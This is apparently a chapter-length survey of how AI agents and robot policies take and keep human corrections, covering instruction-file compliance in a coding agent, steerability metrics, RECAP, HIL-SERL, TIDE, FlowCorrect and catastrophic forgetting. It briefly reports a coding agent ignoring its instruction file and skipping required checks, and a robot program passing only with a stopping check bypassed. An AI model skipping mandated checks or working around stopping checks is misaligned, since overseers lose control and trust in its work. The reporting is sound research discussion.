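An instruction file works only if the agent reads it and follows it. When the general instructions for Sen's assistant just mentioned its file, SORCAR.md, the agent opened it as its first action only 46 per cent of the time. Firmer wording improved the result in tests, but in 91 real tasks the agent was counted as failing to read the file 92 per cent of the time. Some of those failures may be less serious, because the agent sometimes opened the file with a shell command instead of the required reading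 tool.

Sen then banned the shell shortcut and required the agent to read the file in its first tool call. Compliance rose to 100 per cent in tests. Earlier wording had worked better in tests than in real use, so compliance may be lower in practice. The agent must also follow the instructions it reads, and in seven of ten tasks that changed code, it skipped a check that they required.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) treats instruction files as advice. A permission rule or a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can access, works even if the model doesn't follow the file. If the correction is never to change the live database, blocking access to it is safer than adding that instruction to the file.

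Saved memory can fail in the opposite way, when the agent follows a note that is out of date. An earlier version of KISS Sorcar updated a preferences file after each task and loaded it into the next. The notes covered file locations, project conventions and workarounds, and many became outdated as the code changed. In several cases, the agent followed an obsolete note and reintroduced a bug that someone had already fixed. Sen removed the feature, and lasting instructions now go in a file that the user maintains. This depends on the user deleting old corrections as well as adding new ones.

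### How to measure steerability

Research on coding agents has mostly measured how much they can do alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this focus neglects the people who have to direct the agents. A benchmark that records only whether the final code passes its tests gives the same score to an agent that accepts a correction at once and one that has to be told three times.

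They define steerability as an agent's ability to expose and respond to human control during a task. Their main measure is

S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)]

Here τ′ is the sequence of actions the agent takes after a correction, and τ* is a reference sequence showing the change the user intended. The measure averages their similarity over many corrections. A second score compares the points where the agent offers the user a choice with the points where an expert would offer one. In the shop example, a good agent would ask before renaming the field but not before moving the password check.

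The main difficulty is scoring an agent against a reference sequence, because the agent could keep the old app working in several ways, and a good solution that differed from the reference would score badly. InterruptBench avoids this by checking the final result and measuring effort separately, in actions and tokens.

Wang and colleagues propose a measure of adaptability for corrections that should last. It measures how much an agent improves over repeated sessions while keeping its existing abilities. KISS Sorcar's preferences file would have scored badly on keeping existing abilities, because it brought back old bugs.

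None of these measures includes the effort of noticing that something has gone wrong. InterruptBench and SteerSearch also omit it, because software inserts their messages and no one has to watch the agent.

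## How are corrections trained into a model?

A software agent can keep a correction in an instruction file because the correction is easy to put into words. It is much harder to describe how firmly to press a plug into a socket or at what angle to hold a coffee filter. Engineers usually make corrections like these last by training them into the robot's policy, and recent methods use reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

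### Why copying takeovers is not enough

HG-DAgger and Sirius train the policy to copy what the instructor did during a takeover. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) write in *π*0.6* that takeovers can show a robot how to avoid or recover from large mistakes, but that "corrections alone are unlikely to fix all issues". A takeover disrupts the run, and the quality of even expert operators' corrections varies. Takeovers also do little for subtler qualities such as speed. An instructor has no obvious moment to step in when the robot is doing the right thing slowly, and a policy that copies people will tend to work at their pace.

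A takeover can also come too late to address the cause of a fault. Physical Intelligence's web announcement of the same work, *π*0.6* (2025), describes a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The mistake may have been an awkward grasp earlier. An instructor who takes over at the machine shows the robot how to insert a badly held portafilter, but the robot will go on picking it up badly.

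The robot's own attempts are evidence about how to grasp, because some grasps lead to quick success and others don't. Copying all of these attempts would teach the policy to repeat its mistakes, so training has to separate good actions from bad ones. Sirius does this using the timing of takeovers, TIDE uses who was in control, and Amin and colleagues estimate how much each action helped.

### RECAP step by step

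Their method is called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It starts with a VLA that has learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks. After fine-tuning this model on demonstrations of one task, the researchers repeat the following steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when necessary. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
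2. Training fits a value function to all the data collected for the task so far.
3. The system uses the value function to calculate the advantage of each action.
4. It labels each action positive or negative, depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold.
5. Training fits the policy to all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input.

RECAP's value function predicts the expected future reward, called the value, from the camera images and the instruction. Each step before the last has a reward of −1. The last step has a reward of 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative reward if it failed. A value of −600 therefore means that roughly 600 steps remain, and a high risk of failure lowers the value.

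COACH takes a trainer's praise as a sign of an action's advantage. RECAP instead estimates the advantage from recorded attempts, by comparing how things went with what the value function expected:

A(o_t, a_t) = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Here o_t is what the robot observes at step t, a_t is its action, r is the reward and V is the value function. During fine-tuning, N is 50 steps, or one second of movement.

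Suppose the robot is carrying the portafilter to the machine and the value function predicts 600 more steps, so V(o_t) is −600. The next second takes 50 steps whatever happens. The table shows four possible outcomes for that second, with an invented threshold of 10.

| What happens in the next second | Predicted steps left afterwards | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot lines up the portafilter unusually well | 520 | −50 − 520 + 600 = 30 | Positive |
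| It moves forward as expected | 550 | −50 − 550 + 600 = 0 | Negative |
| It hesitates | 600 | −50 − 600 + 600 = −50 | Negative |
| The portafilter tilts in the gripper | 700 | −50 − 700 + 600 = −150 | Negative |

RECAP can teach a robot to work faster because it gives hesitation a negative label, even though few instructors would take over because of it. It can also trace a late failure to an early cause. If awkward grasps have usually led to long struggles at the machine, the predicted number of steps rises as soon as the robot grasps the portafilter badly, so the grasp gets the negative label.

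The threshold determines what share of the data is labelled positive. Amin and colleagues generally set it so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10 per cent.

The label enters the policy as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Training then minimises

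L = −log π(a | o, ℓ) − α log π(a | I, o, ℓ)

averaged over the data, where ℓ is the instruction, I is the label and α is a weight. Both terms are ordinary behaviour cloning, one without the label and one with it. In practice, the researchers get the same effect by leaving out the label 30 per cent of the time. When the robot works alone, its input always contains the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that the value function rated highly.

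Engineers can strengthen this effect after training by choosing actions in proportion to

π(a | o, ℓ) × [π(a | positive, o, ℓ) / π(a | o, ℓ)]^β

With β = 1, the result is the policy with the positive label. If the label doubles the probability of an action, β = 2 makes the action four times as likely as without the label, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Amin and colleagues use values above 1 sparingly because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

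Many other methods discard bad actions or give them little weight. The researchers tested one of these, advantage-weighted regression, on the T-shirt and shorts data. The resulting policy had a reasonable success rate but was much slower than RECAP's. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was stable only when they restricted each update to a very small change, and it performed far worse than RECAP.

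### Two choices about corrections and retraining

RECAP makes an exception for takeovers by labeling every human action as positive, whatever advantage the value function would give it. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. The exception may also keep useful recoveries from being labeled negative, since they often begin by backing away from the goal, which a value function with little training could score as lost time.

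The assumption is hard to reconcile with the researchers' warning that experts vary in quality. Under it, a slow or clumsy takeover gets the same label as the robot's best work. This is a greater risk with less skilled instructors.

The exception covers only the human's actions. The value function still labels the robot's actions in the same attempt, so RECAP can learn from the seconds before a takeover instead of discarding them.

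The other choice is where each round of training begins. RECAP fine-tunes the original pretrained model on all the data for the task, rather than continuing from the previous round's policy. It retrains the value function in the same way and uses it to relabel the data. Amin and colleagues found that this helps to avoid drift, the build-up of unintended changes over several rounds. For example, if an early value function labels some actions wrongly, the next round can correct the labels and train a policy that never learned from the wrong ones. The drawback is that each round repeats the training on old data, and the researchers say that continuing from the latest model might also work.

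### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput (successful completions per hour). The table compares the final policies with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone.

| Task and time limit | New attempts | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds, all without corrections | Throughput up by 50%; success above 90% |
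| Folding varied laundry, 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box, 600 seconds | 600 without corrections and 360 with, in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled after two rounds |

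For the varied laundry task, the researchers measured performance on button-up shirts, one of the hardest of the 11 item types. This was the only task whose final success rate stayed below about 90 per cent. Box assembly got slower after the first round of corrections and practice, then improved in the second, so one round doesn't guarantee progress.

The robots also worked for long periods. Physical Intelligence shows one making espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., although the paper gives the run as 13 hours. Another folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and a third assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. These runs show that the policies could keep working beyond a short test, but the company gives no failure rates for them.

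It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from corrections, because the harder tasks all combined corrections with practice and the researchers did not repeat any of them without corrections. The T-shirt task used no corrections, so practice and outcome labels were enough to improve a policy that was already fairly good. That policy had become nearly as fast as the expert, which made it hard for the expert to correct.

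In a further test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of RECAP, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. According to the main text, this test used no takeovers, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections alongside about 1,000 without. The result shows that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but not that practice alone would have done so.

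### HIL-SERL: a new policy in a few hours

The case for corrections is clearer in an earlier system, HIL-SERL. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes it. HIL-SERL trains a small policy for a single task from the beginning and keeps updating it while the robot works, whereas RECAP improves a large pretrained policy in separate rounds of data collection and training. Only the part of HIL-SERL's network that processes images is pretrained.

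To prepare, an operator spends about five minutes steering the robot to collect 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which are used to train a classifier to recognise when the task is done. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practises while the operator watches and takes over with a hand-held controller when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong.

HIL-SERL uses two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates their future reward, Q(s, a). Training moves each estimate towards

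r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action that the actor would choose there, and γ is slightly less than 1. The classifier gives a reward only for completing the task. If γ is 0.99, that reward is worth 0.37 from 100 steps away and 0.61 from 50 steps away, so the actor learns to finish sooner.

HIL-SERL puts takeovers in two data stores, one with the demonstrations and one with the robot's own practice. Each training batch draws equally from both, so human corrections appear often even when practice makes up most of the data. The critic estimates how good a correction was from what happened next, whereas RECAP assumes that it was good. The actor can then learn to do something better than the correction.

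Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that complete the task, because these can make the critic's value estimates too high and destabilise training. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

The researchers compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, giving both methods the same number of attempts and aiming for a similar number of takeovers. The table shows results for five of the 12 individual tasks, with 100 trials for each.

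| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per task, HG-DAgger | Time per task, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Attaching a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
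| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial of all 12 tasks, while the copying methods had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent. It learned each task except the timing belt in 1 to 2.5 hours. For two of the 12 tasks, the comparison used plain behaviour cloning instead of HG-DAgger because the movements were too fast for useful takeovers. One of these tasks was knocking a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip.

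The researchers also trained the robot without corrections but with 200 demonstrations, roughly ten times the usual number.

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the memory card and dashboard panel tasks, a large number of demonstrations could not replace corrections made during practice, though the robot could learn to flip an object without corrections. When trained with HG-DAgger, the robot received similar amounts of human help on the first two tasks and still did badly, so the benefit came from combining corrections with reinforcement learning.

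### RL Token: training a small module

HIL-SERL is fast because its networks are small, but they lack the broad knowledge of a VLA. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) combine this speed with a VLA's knowledge by training a small actor and critic on top of a frozen VLA. They first adapt the VLA, in this case π0.6, with one to ten hours of demonstrations. They then train a network to compress the VLA's internal features into a short list of numbers, the RL token. A second network has to reconstruct the features from the token, so the token must retain most of their information.

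The VLA and the compressor stay fixed from then on. At each decision, the VLA proposes a chunk of movement ã. The actor takes in this proposal, the RL token and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs its own chunk a of ten actions. Training minimises

L = −Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the actor's information about the situation. The first term favours movements that the critic rates highly, and the second keeps them close to the proposal. The actor could satisfy the second term just by copying the VLA, so training hides the proposal half of the time.

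When a person takes over, the system records their movement as both the action and the proposal. The second term then pulls the actor towards that movement instead of the VLA's, while the critic learns from what happened next how well the movement worked.

Xu and colleagues trained the robot only on the hardest part of each task, usually 5 to 20 seconds long, and left the rest to the VLA. The four tasks were driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. Each needed between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data. The robot became up to three times as fast on the hard part, and its success rate on the screw task rose from 20 to 65 per cent.

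On the Ethernet task, the researchers compared reinforcement learning with copying by also fine-tuning the VLA on the takeovers from the same training, as in DAgger. The fine-tuned VLA reached a success rate similar to RL Token's but improved much less in speed. With RL Token, half of the insertion attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The robot also learned to press and wiggle a connector that caught on the socket, a technique that none of the demonstrations showed.

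HIL-SERL failed on the same task. This robot chose actions 50 times a second, compared with ten in the original system, so the final reward had to influence decisions many more steps back. RL Token reduces the number of steps by treating ten actions as a single decision. The HIL-SERL policy could also explore a larger space than in the original experiments. HIL-SERL's perfect scores therefore depended on the original system's slower control rate and smaller exploration space.

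RL Token still needs a person to judge success, correct the robot and decide when the small actor should take control, though a final round of fine-tuning can teach the VLA to make that last decision. *eRLT* (2026) also keeps the VLA frozen, and finds that using some of its internal features can work better than using all of them, although the best selection varies between tasks.

### Learning from a fleet at work

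Training a small module for each task becomes impractical when robots have many jobs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, instead trained one VLA for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involved restocking a grocery shop, and the other four were making tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. Training began with stored demonstrations, earlier attempts and recordings in which people deliberately explored failures. The robots then worked for four hours, producing about 60 hours of data, while a central computer repeatedly updated the policy and sent it back to them.

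The system stores takeovers alongside the robots' own actions and rewards both according to whether the attempt succeeded. Unlike RECAP, it does not label human actions as good in advance. But a robot's mistake may look harmless if a person rescues the task immediately afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that looking many steps ahead worked less well during this stage, possibly because the steps mixed human and robot control, so they evaluated each chunk of movement using only the situation at its end.

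The value function predicts a range of possible values instead of a single average. When the range is wide, training uses a more cautious estimate. On the four long tasks, this method scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a version that predicted a single number.

| Method | Average score, all eight tasks | Average score, four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
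| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Learning while Deploying, stored data only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Learning while Deploying, with the fleet | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The scores for the long tasks include partial credit, so 0.91 doesn't mean that the robots completed 91 per cent of them. Wang and colleagues also had to adapt RECAP to train one policy for many tasks, which its designers had not done in their tests. Neither group compared results with and without takeovers.

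*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) separates the effects of corrections and practice more clearly. The researchers trained policies for five tasks with up to 96 robots and tested them on two robots that had contributed no data. Policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 36.3 per cent of the time on average. The average was 81.0 per cent after HG-DAgger training with corrections from many robots, and 97.3 per cent after the robots then practised without further corrections.

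On average, the policies trained with corrections did about as well as the study's six human operators, who succeeded roughly 81 per cent of the time by remote control. The policies outperformed the operators on all five tasks only after practising alone. This fits the idea that copying people limits a policy to roughly their level, although the policies and operators differed more on individual tasks.

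In the practice stage, operators only labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watched for safety. After a failure, the system took up to three seconds of the robot's observations from shortly before the attempt ended. It then searched successful attempts by all the robots for the ten most similar stretches, and trained the policy on those more often. On a phone-packing task with 16 robots, this method gave a success rate of 86.7 per cent, compared with 64.2 per cent when training sampled all the successes equally.

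The fleet method also beat RECAP and RL Token by about 12 percentage points on average, although both used additional human corrections. The comparison favours the fleet method because RL Token was trained on only one robot and RECAP for only one round.

With only eight robots, practice without corrections lowered the success rate on two of the five tasks, perhaps because the robots had too few successes to match the variety of their failures. HG-DAgger, which uses corrections, stopped improving on two tasks as the fleet grew and got worse on a third. The researchers suggest that people may have been unable to watch so many robots closely. The study did not test whether the robots could skip corrections and practise straight after the demonstrations, when they still failed almost two-thirds of the time.

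## Is it better to fix a fault at once or to retrain?

Retraining can remove a fault that many robots in a fleet share, but few people would retrain because a single arm stopped short of a cup. A quick fix changes what the robot does now without changing its weights. To make a change last, engineers can alter the weights, store text for the machine to consult, or attach a small extra network. The table lists changes from the shortest-lived to the most far-reaching.

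| Change | When it takes effect | What it reaches | Risk to old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias for one run | At once, or on the next attempt | A few seconds of one task | None once the run is over |
| Text that the machine consults | Within seconds or minutes | Any task for which the machine finds the text relevant | Weights stay the same, but a bad rule can spoil a task that used to work |
| Small added module | After roughly half an hour of training | Situations like the corrected ones | Limited, if the module stays off elsewhere |
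| Online updates to the whole model | Every few attempts | Potentially everything the model does | High without old data in the training mix |
| Periodic retraining | At the next training round | Potentially everything the model does | Lower if the old data is included, but each new version needs testing |

The push that Kwon and colleagues add in CorrectVLA is the shortest-lived kind of change, although people can save the sentence that prompted it for later attempts.

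### Corrections stored as text

A robot that plans with a language model can keep a correction as a written rule and use it in later tasks. Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) built one such system, DROC, described in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*. It uses GPT-4 to break an instruction into steps and write a short program for each.

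Suppose a user tells a robot to "put the scissors in the top drawer", and it reaches for the scissors while the drawer is still shut. The user says, "You should open the drawer first." GPT-4 classifies this as a correction to the plan and writes a new plan. When the gripper then misses the drawer handle, the user says "move a little bit to the right" and then "a bit more". The second phrase can be understood only from the first, so DROC retrieves the previous exchange before it generates the movement, which LILAC couldn't do.

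After each completed step or plan, GPT-4 extracts whatever might be useful again, such as a rule that the robot has only one hand, or the position from which it finally grasped the handle. For a new task, GPT-4 picks out earlier tasks of the same kind, and an image model then finds the one whose object looks most similar. Appearance matters because a drawer with a horizontal handle needs a different grasp from one with a knob, even if the instruction is the same.

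In the first round, DROC needed less than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, an earlier program-writing system that treats each correction as a new instruction. DROC had little stored knowledge at that point, so its lead came from interpreting corrections better. After two rounds with changed objects and positions, it needed few or no corrections.

Zha and colleagues tested whether rules carried over to different tasks by comparing DROC with a version that saved whole plans without extracting rules from them. The table gives the average number of corrections on the new task.

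| Kind of rule | Example | With extracted rules | With saved plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's preference | Stationery goes in the white drawer | 0.5 | 1 |
| What is feasible | The robot has only one hand | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | Clothes of the same type go together | 0 | 1.5 |
| State of the scene | The white shelf is full | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The rules saved about one correction per task. Each scenario ran only three times. Three of the researchers gave the corrections to individual movements, so newcomers might need more attempts to store a usable rule.

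In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer with people's own corrections. In their system, ARCHITECT, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program that calls tools for detecting objects, planning grasps and moving the arm. After a failure, a person explains what went wrong, and the model rewrites the program and records the lesson in a skill file. It loads every skill file before writing the next program, whereas DROC retrieves only what seems relevant.

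In one case, a person told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf and not to let go too early. The resulting file covers any object, including cups and bowls, that the robot has to place on a surface of uncertain height. The robot moves down by up to 25 centimetres, stops when the resistance reaches about five newtons, and only then opens the gripper.

Six people first corrected the robot as it placed a cup upright on a table. The second task was to place a pasta box upright on a shelf. With no stored skills, the robot needed 4.67 corrections per trial on this task. When it used each person's skill files from the first task, it needed 0.83, and three of the six people gave no corrections.

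The researchers also ran the second task without any human help. The robot failed all six trials without the skill files and succeeded in four of six with them. Since nobody was correcting the robot, the gain can't be due to people getting better at phrasing corrections. It did depend on how much each person had taught the robot earlier. The robot succeeded with the box for all three people who had given at least two corrections on the cup task, but for only one of the three who had given one. Chen and colleagues point out that a grasp can succeed by luck, and then nobody corrects it and the library gains no rule.

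The source of the corrections also mattered. In a separate test on eight tasks, ARCHITECT succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts after up to five rounds of expert correction per task, compared with 38 per cent when a vision-language model wrote the corrections.

### Lessons from the robot's own attempts

A robot can also write its own lessons. In *Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot through a system called LEXP. The system stores each lesson with the conditions under which it applies, the evidence for it and its known limits. If a lesson conflicts with the current camera images, the images take precedence.

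Over 12 tasks with three trials each, Astra succeeded in 2 of 36 trials when it had no record of its earlier actions. It succeeded in 19 with a record of those actions and their results, and in 23 with LEXP. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary memory, and the four extra successes are weak evidence that LEXP helps further.

The stored lessons seem to matter more in longer tasks. On three tasks (moving bread with tongs, sorting items and searching drawers), the full system succeeded in seven of nine trials. Without stored lessons it succeeded in three, no more than with ordinary memory alone. In the bread task, the robot needed a clear view of the tips of the tongs. In the first attempt, it took 333 seconds to try a way of getting that view. In the next two, it moved its free arm's camera into place after 88 and 83 seconds.

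The main trials show that written lessons can help a frozen model in later attempts. No person corrected the robot in these trials, so they do not show how well LEXP would store and reuse a person's corrections.

Lessons stored as text can be easy to inspect and delete, but they don't guarantee that old skills survive. *RoboDoctor* (2026), which also stores lessons while keeping the model's weights fixed, acknowledges that a revision may fail to improve performance. *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) describes robot agents that revise their own code. In one example, the researchers replayed a saved program for placing a mug at a coffee machine, using a later version of the surrounding code. The program completed the task only when they bypassed a single stopping check in that code. A higher score on selected tests had not shown that earlier programs would still work. The agent's instructions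 therefore require it to test past successes that a change might affect, as well as the failure it is trying to fix.

### A small module for near misses

Written rules can't help a policy that takes no text or has never learned to follow them. For these policies, engineers can freeze the original network and train a small addition to it. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for near misses, such as a gripper closing two centimetres short of a cup.

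The instructor wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the hand controller slightly in the right direction while holding down a button on it. The robot adds a smoothed version of that movement to its own. When the instructor releases the button, the added movement fades and the policy continues.

The policy turns random noise into a movement over several steps, and FlowCorrect trains an adapter with about 10,000 parameters to alter the direction of each step:

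new direction = f(x) + α v(x)

Here x is the unfinished movement, f is the frozen policy's direction, v is the adapter's addition and α is a gate. The gate is another small network, trained to recognise situations in which the instructor made a correction. In operation, the system rounds α to 0 or 1, so the original policy acts unchanged when α is 0.

At step n of N, training pushes the new direction towards

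v* = (a* − x) / (1 − n/N)

where a* is the corrected movement. If the unfinished movement is still two centimetres short halfway through the process, v* is 2/0.5 = 4. At that rate, the remaining half covers exactly two centimetres.

Welte and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm. They trained a separate policy for each of four tasks from eight demonstrations, then chose four starting conditions per task in which the policy usually or always failed. For each condition they recorded ten corrected attempts. They also added five successful, uncorrected attempts to the training data. The table compares the adapter with retraining the whole policy on the same data.

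| Task | Original policy | FlowCorrect | Whole policy retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing a cube | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Pouring | 4 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Turning a cup upright | 0 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Inserting a part | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

FlowCorrect achieved at least 80 per cent success on previously failed cases in every task. Its overall success rate was 84 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for retraining.

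To check performance on the old cases, the researchers ran each task from 30 positions spread over the area covered by the demonstrations. Average success was 50 per cent for the original policy, 65 per cent with FlowCorrect and 57.5 per cent after retraining. Much of FlowCorrect's gain came from the gate, since success was only 54 per cent without it. Retraining substantially reduced success on the insertion task, where small errors matter most.

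The check is encouraging but limited. The average can rise even if the robot now fails at some positions where it used to succeed, and a policy that failed half the time had fewer successes to lose. Each policy also handled only one task, so the test doesn't measure how such a module would affect a general-purpose robot's other skills.

Training the adapter took 30 minutes on average, compared with 53 for retraining, and needed less than a quarter of the graphics memory. But the adapter was less flexible. When the robot had to pour into a smaller cup, FlowCorrect succeeded in two of ten attempts and the retrained policy in all ten. In the cube task, two of the faults lay close together but needed corrections in different directions. FlowCorrect fixed one of them completely and succeeded in only three of ten attempts on the other.

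### Retraining the whole model during the session

TIDE, the system that Gu and colleagues built, updates most of a three-billion-parameter policy while the robot is still working. It runs as a loop:

1. The robot attempts the task, and an operator takes over when necessary.
2. The system records each action and whether the human or the policy produced it.
3. At the end of the attempt, the operator confirms whether it succeeded, and the system discards failures.
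4. Eight graphics processors keep training the policy on the new recordings and the original demonstrations.
5. After every five successful attempts, the system releases new weights, which the robot loads before a later attempt.

The source label records who acted but not how well they acted. The policy receives this label as an extra input during training, so it can learn from its own successful runs without treating them as human demonstrations.

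Gu and colleagues tested the value of the labels on one task, fitting a screwdriver bit into a holder. Each version made 20 unaided attempts, each scored on two stages, picking up the bit and inserting it.

| Version | Progress | Stages completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full TIDE | 80% | 32 of 40 |
| Human actions only, from the new data | 67.5% | 27 of 40 |
| Both sources, without labels | 65% | 26 of 40 |

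Adding the robot's own actions without labels was no better than leaving them out. The full system differed from the others by five or six stages, but each had only one training session, so the difference may be partly chance.

The session for this task recorded 21.6 minutes of successful work, of which the operator controlled only 48 seconds. TIDE takes five-sixths of its training examples from the new data and splits these equally between human and robot control. By the end, the operator's 48 seconds supplied about 42 per cent of all training examples, so a few clumsy takeovers could do a lot of harm, as with RoboPocket.

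To test whether updating during the session helped, the researchers also collected data for the same length of time with a policy that stayed fixed, then gave it the same amount of training afterwards. The two approaches performed about equally well on the four tasks. TIDE completed as many attempts as the version trained afterwards on the bit task, one more out of 20 on each of two towel tasks, and two more when packing a chain into a box. Both made more progress than a policy that received extra demonstrations instead.

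TIDE's advantage is therefore that the robot improves during the session, which takes less than an hour, so the operator can see whether a correction has worked and give another if it hasn't. When training follows collection, the operator has to wait until both are finished. RoboPocket offers similarly quick feedback without moving a robot.

*SOP* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of robots, which send their experience to a central computer that continuously updates a shared policy. The system can run HG-DAgger or RECAP this way, although both originally trained policies in separate rounds.

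Gu and colleagues did not test whether the policy kept its skills over the long term. A robot that folds towels better after an hour might have become worse at something it used to do well. Gu and colleagues also used only one robot and did not repeat the sessions to measure how much results vary.

### Why new training erases old skills

A policy uses the same weights for all its tasks, so if the new training data covers only cups, training doesn't penalize changes that ruin its other skills. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

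In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained the policy π0.5 on five tasks, one after another: stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with partial credit. After training on the last task, the policy scored 85 on pushing the box, 20 on stacking bowls and 0 on hanging the cup.

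The standard remedy is replay, which mixes some old recordings into the new training data. With replay, the final policy scored 95 or more on all five tasks, and the average rose from 31.4 to 97.2. A second series of five two-armed tasks gave almost the same result.

The researchers measured forgetting as

F = average of (final score − score just after learning)

over all tasks except the last. A negative value means that the robot lost skill. Without replay, F was −81.0 for the one-armed tasks. The next table shows how it changed with the share of training batches that came from old data.

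| Share of batches from old data | F |
|---|---|
| 5% | −21.1 |
| 10% | −8.75 |
| 20% | +1.5 |
| 50% | +8.7 |

At 50 per cent, the robot remembered the old tasks best but had trouble learning new ones, so Zhu and colleagues chose 20 per cent. Although each one-armed task had 500 demonstrations, keeping a total of ten recordings from the earlier tasks was enough to bring F to about zero. When one-armed and two-armed tasks alternated, however, the robot needed more replay, with extra weight on the two-armed tasks.

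*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) sounds more optimistic, but its results are similar. In simulation, replaying some old data nearly eliminated forgetting in two large pretrained models. Without replay, their success rates on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points.

The same study found that a lost skill may be easier to recover than it looks. When π0 was retrained on a task it seemed to have forgotten, it regained its best performance in about 6 to 11 per cent of the original training steps. A small model without pretraining often needed more steps than it had the first time. The retraining used the full set of old demonstrations, so a developer who has deleted them can't count on the same recovery.

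These experiments are a harsher test than most corrections, because each stage taught a different task, while a correction usually concerns a task the robot already knows. But old data mattered even in Welte and colleagues' single-task tests. When they retrained the whole policy without the five uncorrected attempts, average success across the 30 positions fell to 37 per cent, below the original policy's 50 per cent. TIDE takes one-sixth of its examples from old demonstrations, but these come from the current task and do little to preserve performance on other tasks.

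Retraining on everything at once avoids training in a fixed order, and RECAP's restarts from its original model serve a similar purpose. But retraining on all tasks together isn't automatically better. Zhu and colleagues trained a policy on all five one-armed tasks together for 24,000 steps, the same total they used to train on the tasks in sequence with replay, and it averaged 82.6. Much of the gap between the two methods came from one task, pressing the button. Adding a single new task with replay took 5,000 steps, so retraining from the beginning for every change takes far more training steps per update.

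### When training pays for itself

Suppose that an instructor needs one minute to correct a fault each time it occurs, and that a training session to remove it takes an hour of someone's time. If training works perfectly and costs nothing else, it pays for itself after 60 recurrences. A fuller estimate is

n = (H + G + R) / (m × s)

where n is the number of recurrences needed, H is the human time for the session, G is the computing cost converted into human time, R is the time for checking old skills, m is the time per correction and s is the share of recurrences that training prevents.

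A session like TIDE's uses eight graphics processors for up to an hour. At a hypothetical $3 per processor-hour, a full hour costs $24. If the instructor's time is worth $30 an hour, that equals 48 minutes of the instructor's work. If someone has to watch and reset the scene, checking ten old tasks with 20 one-minute attempts each adds 200 minutes of work.

| What the estimate includes | Recurrences needed |
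|---|---|
| One-hour session only | 60 |
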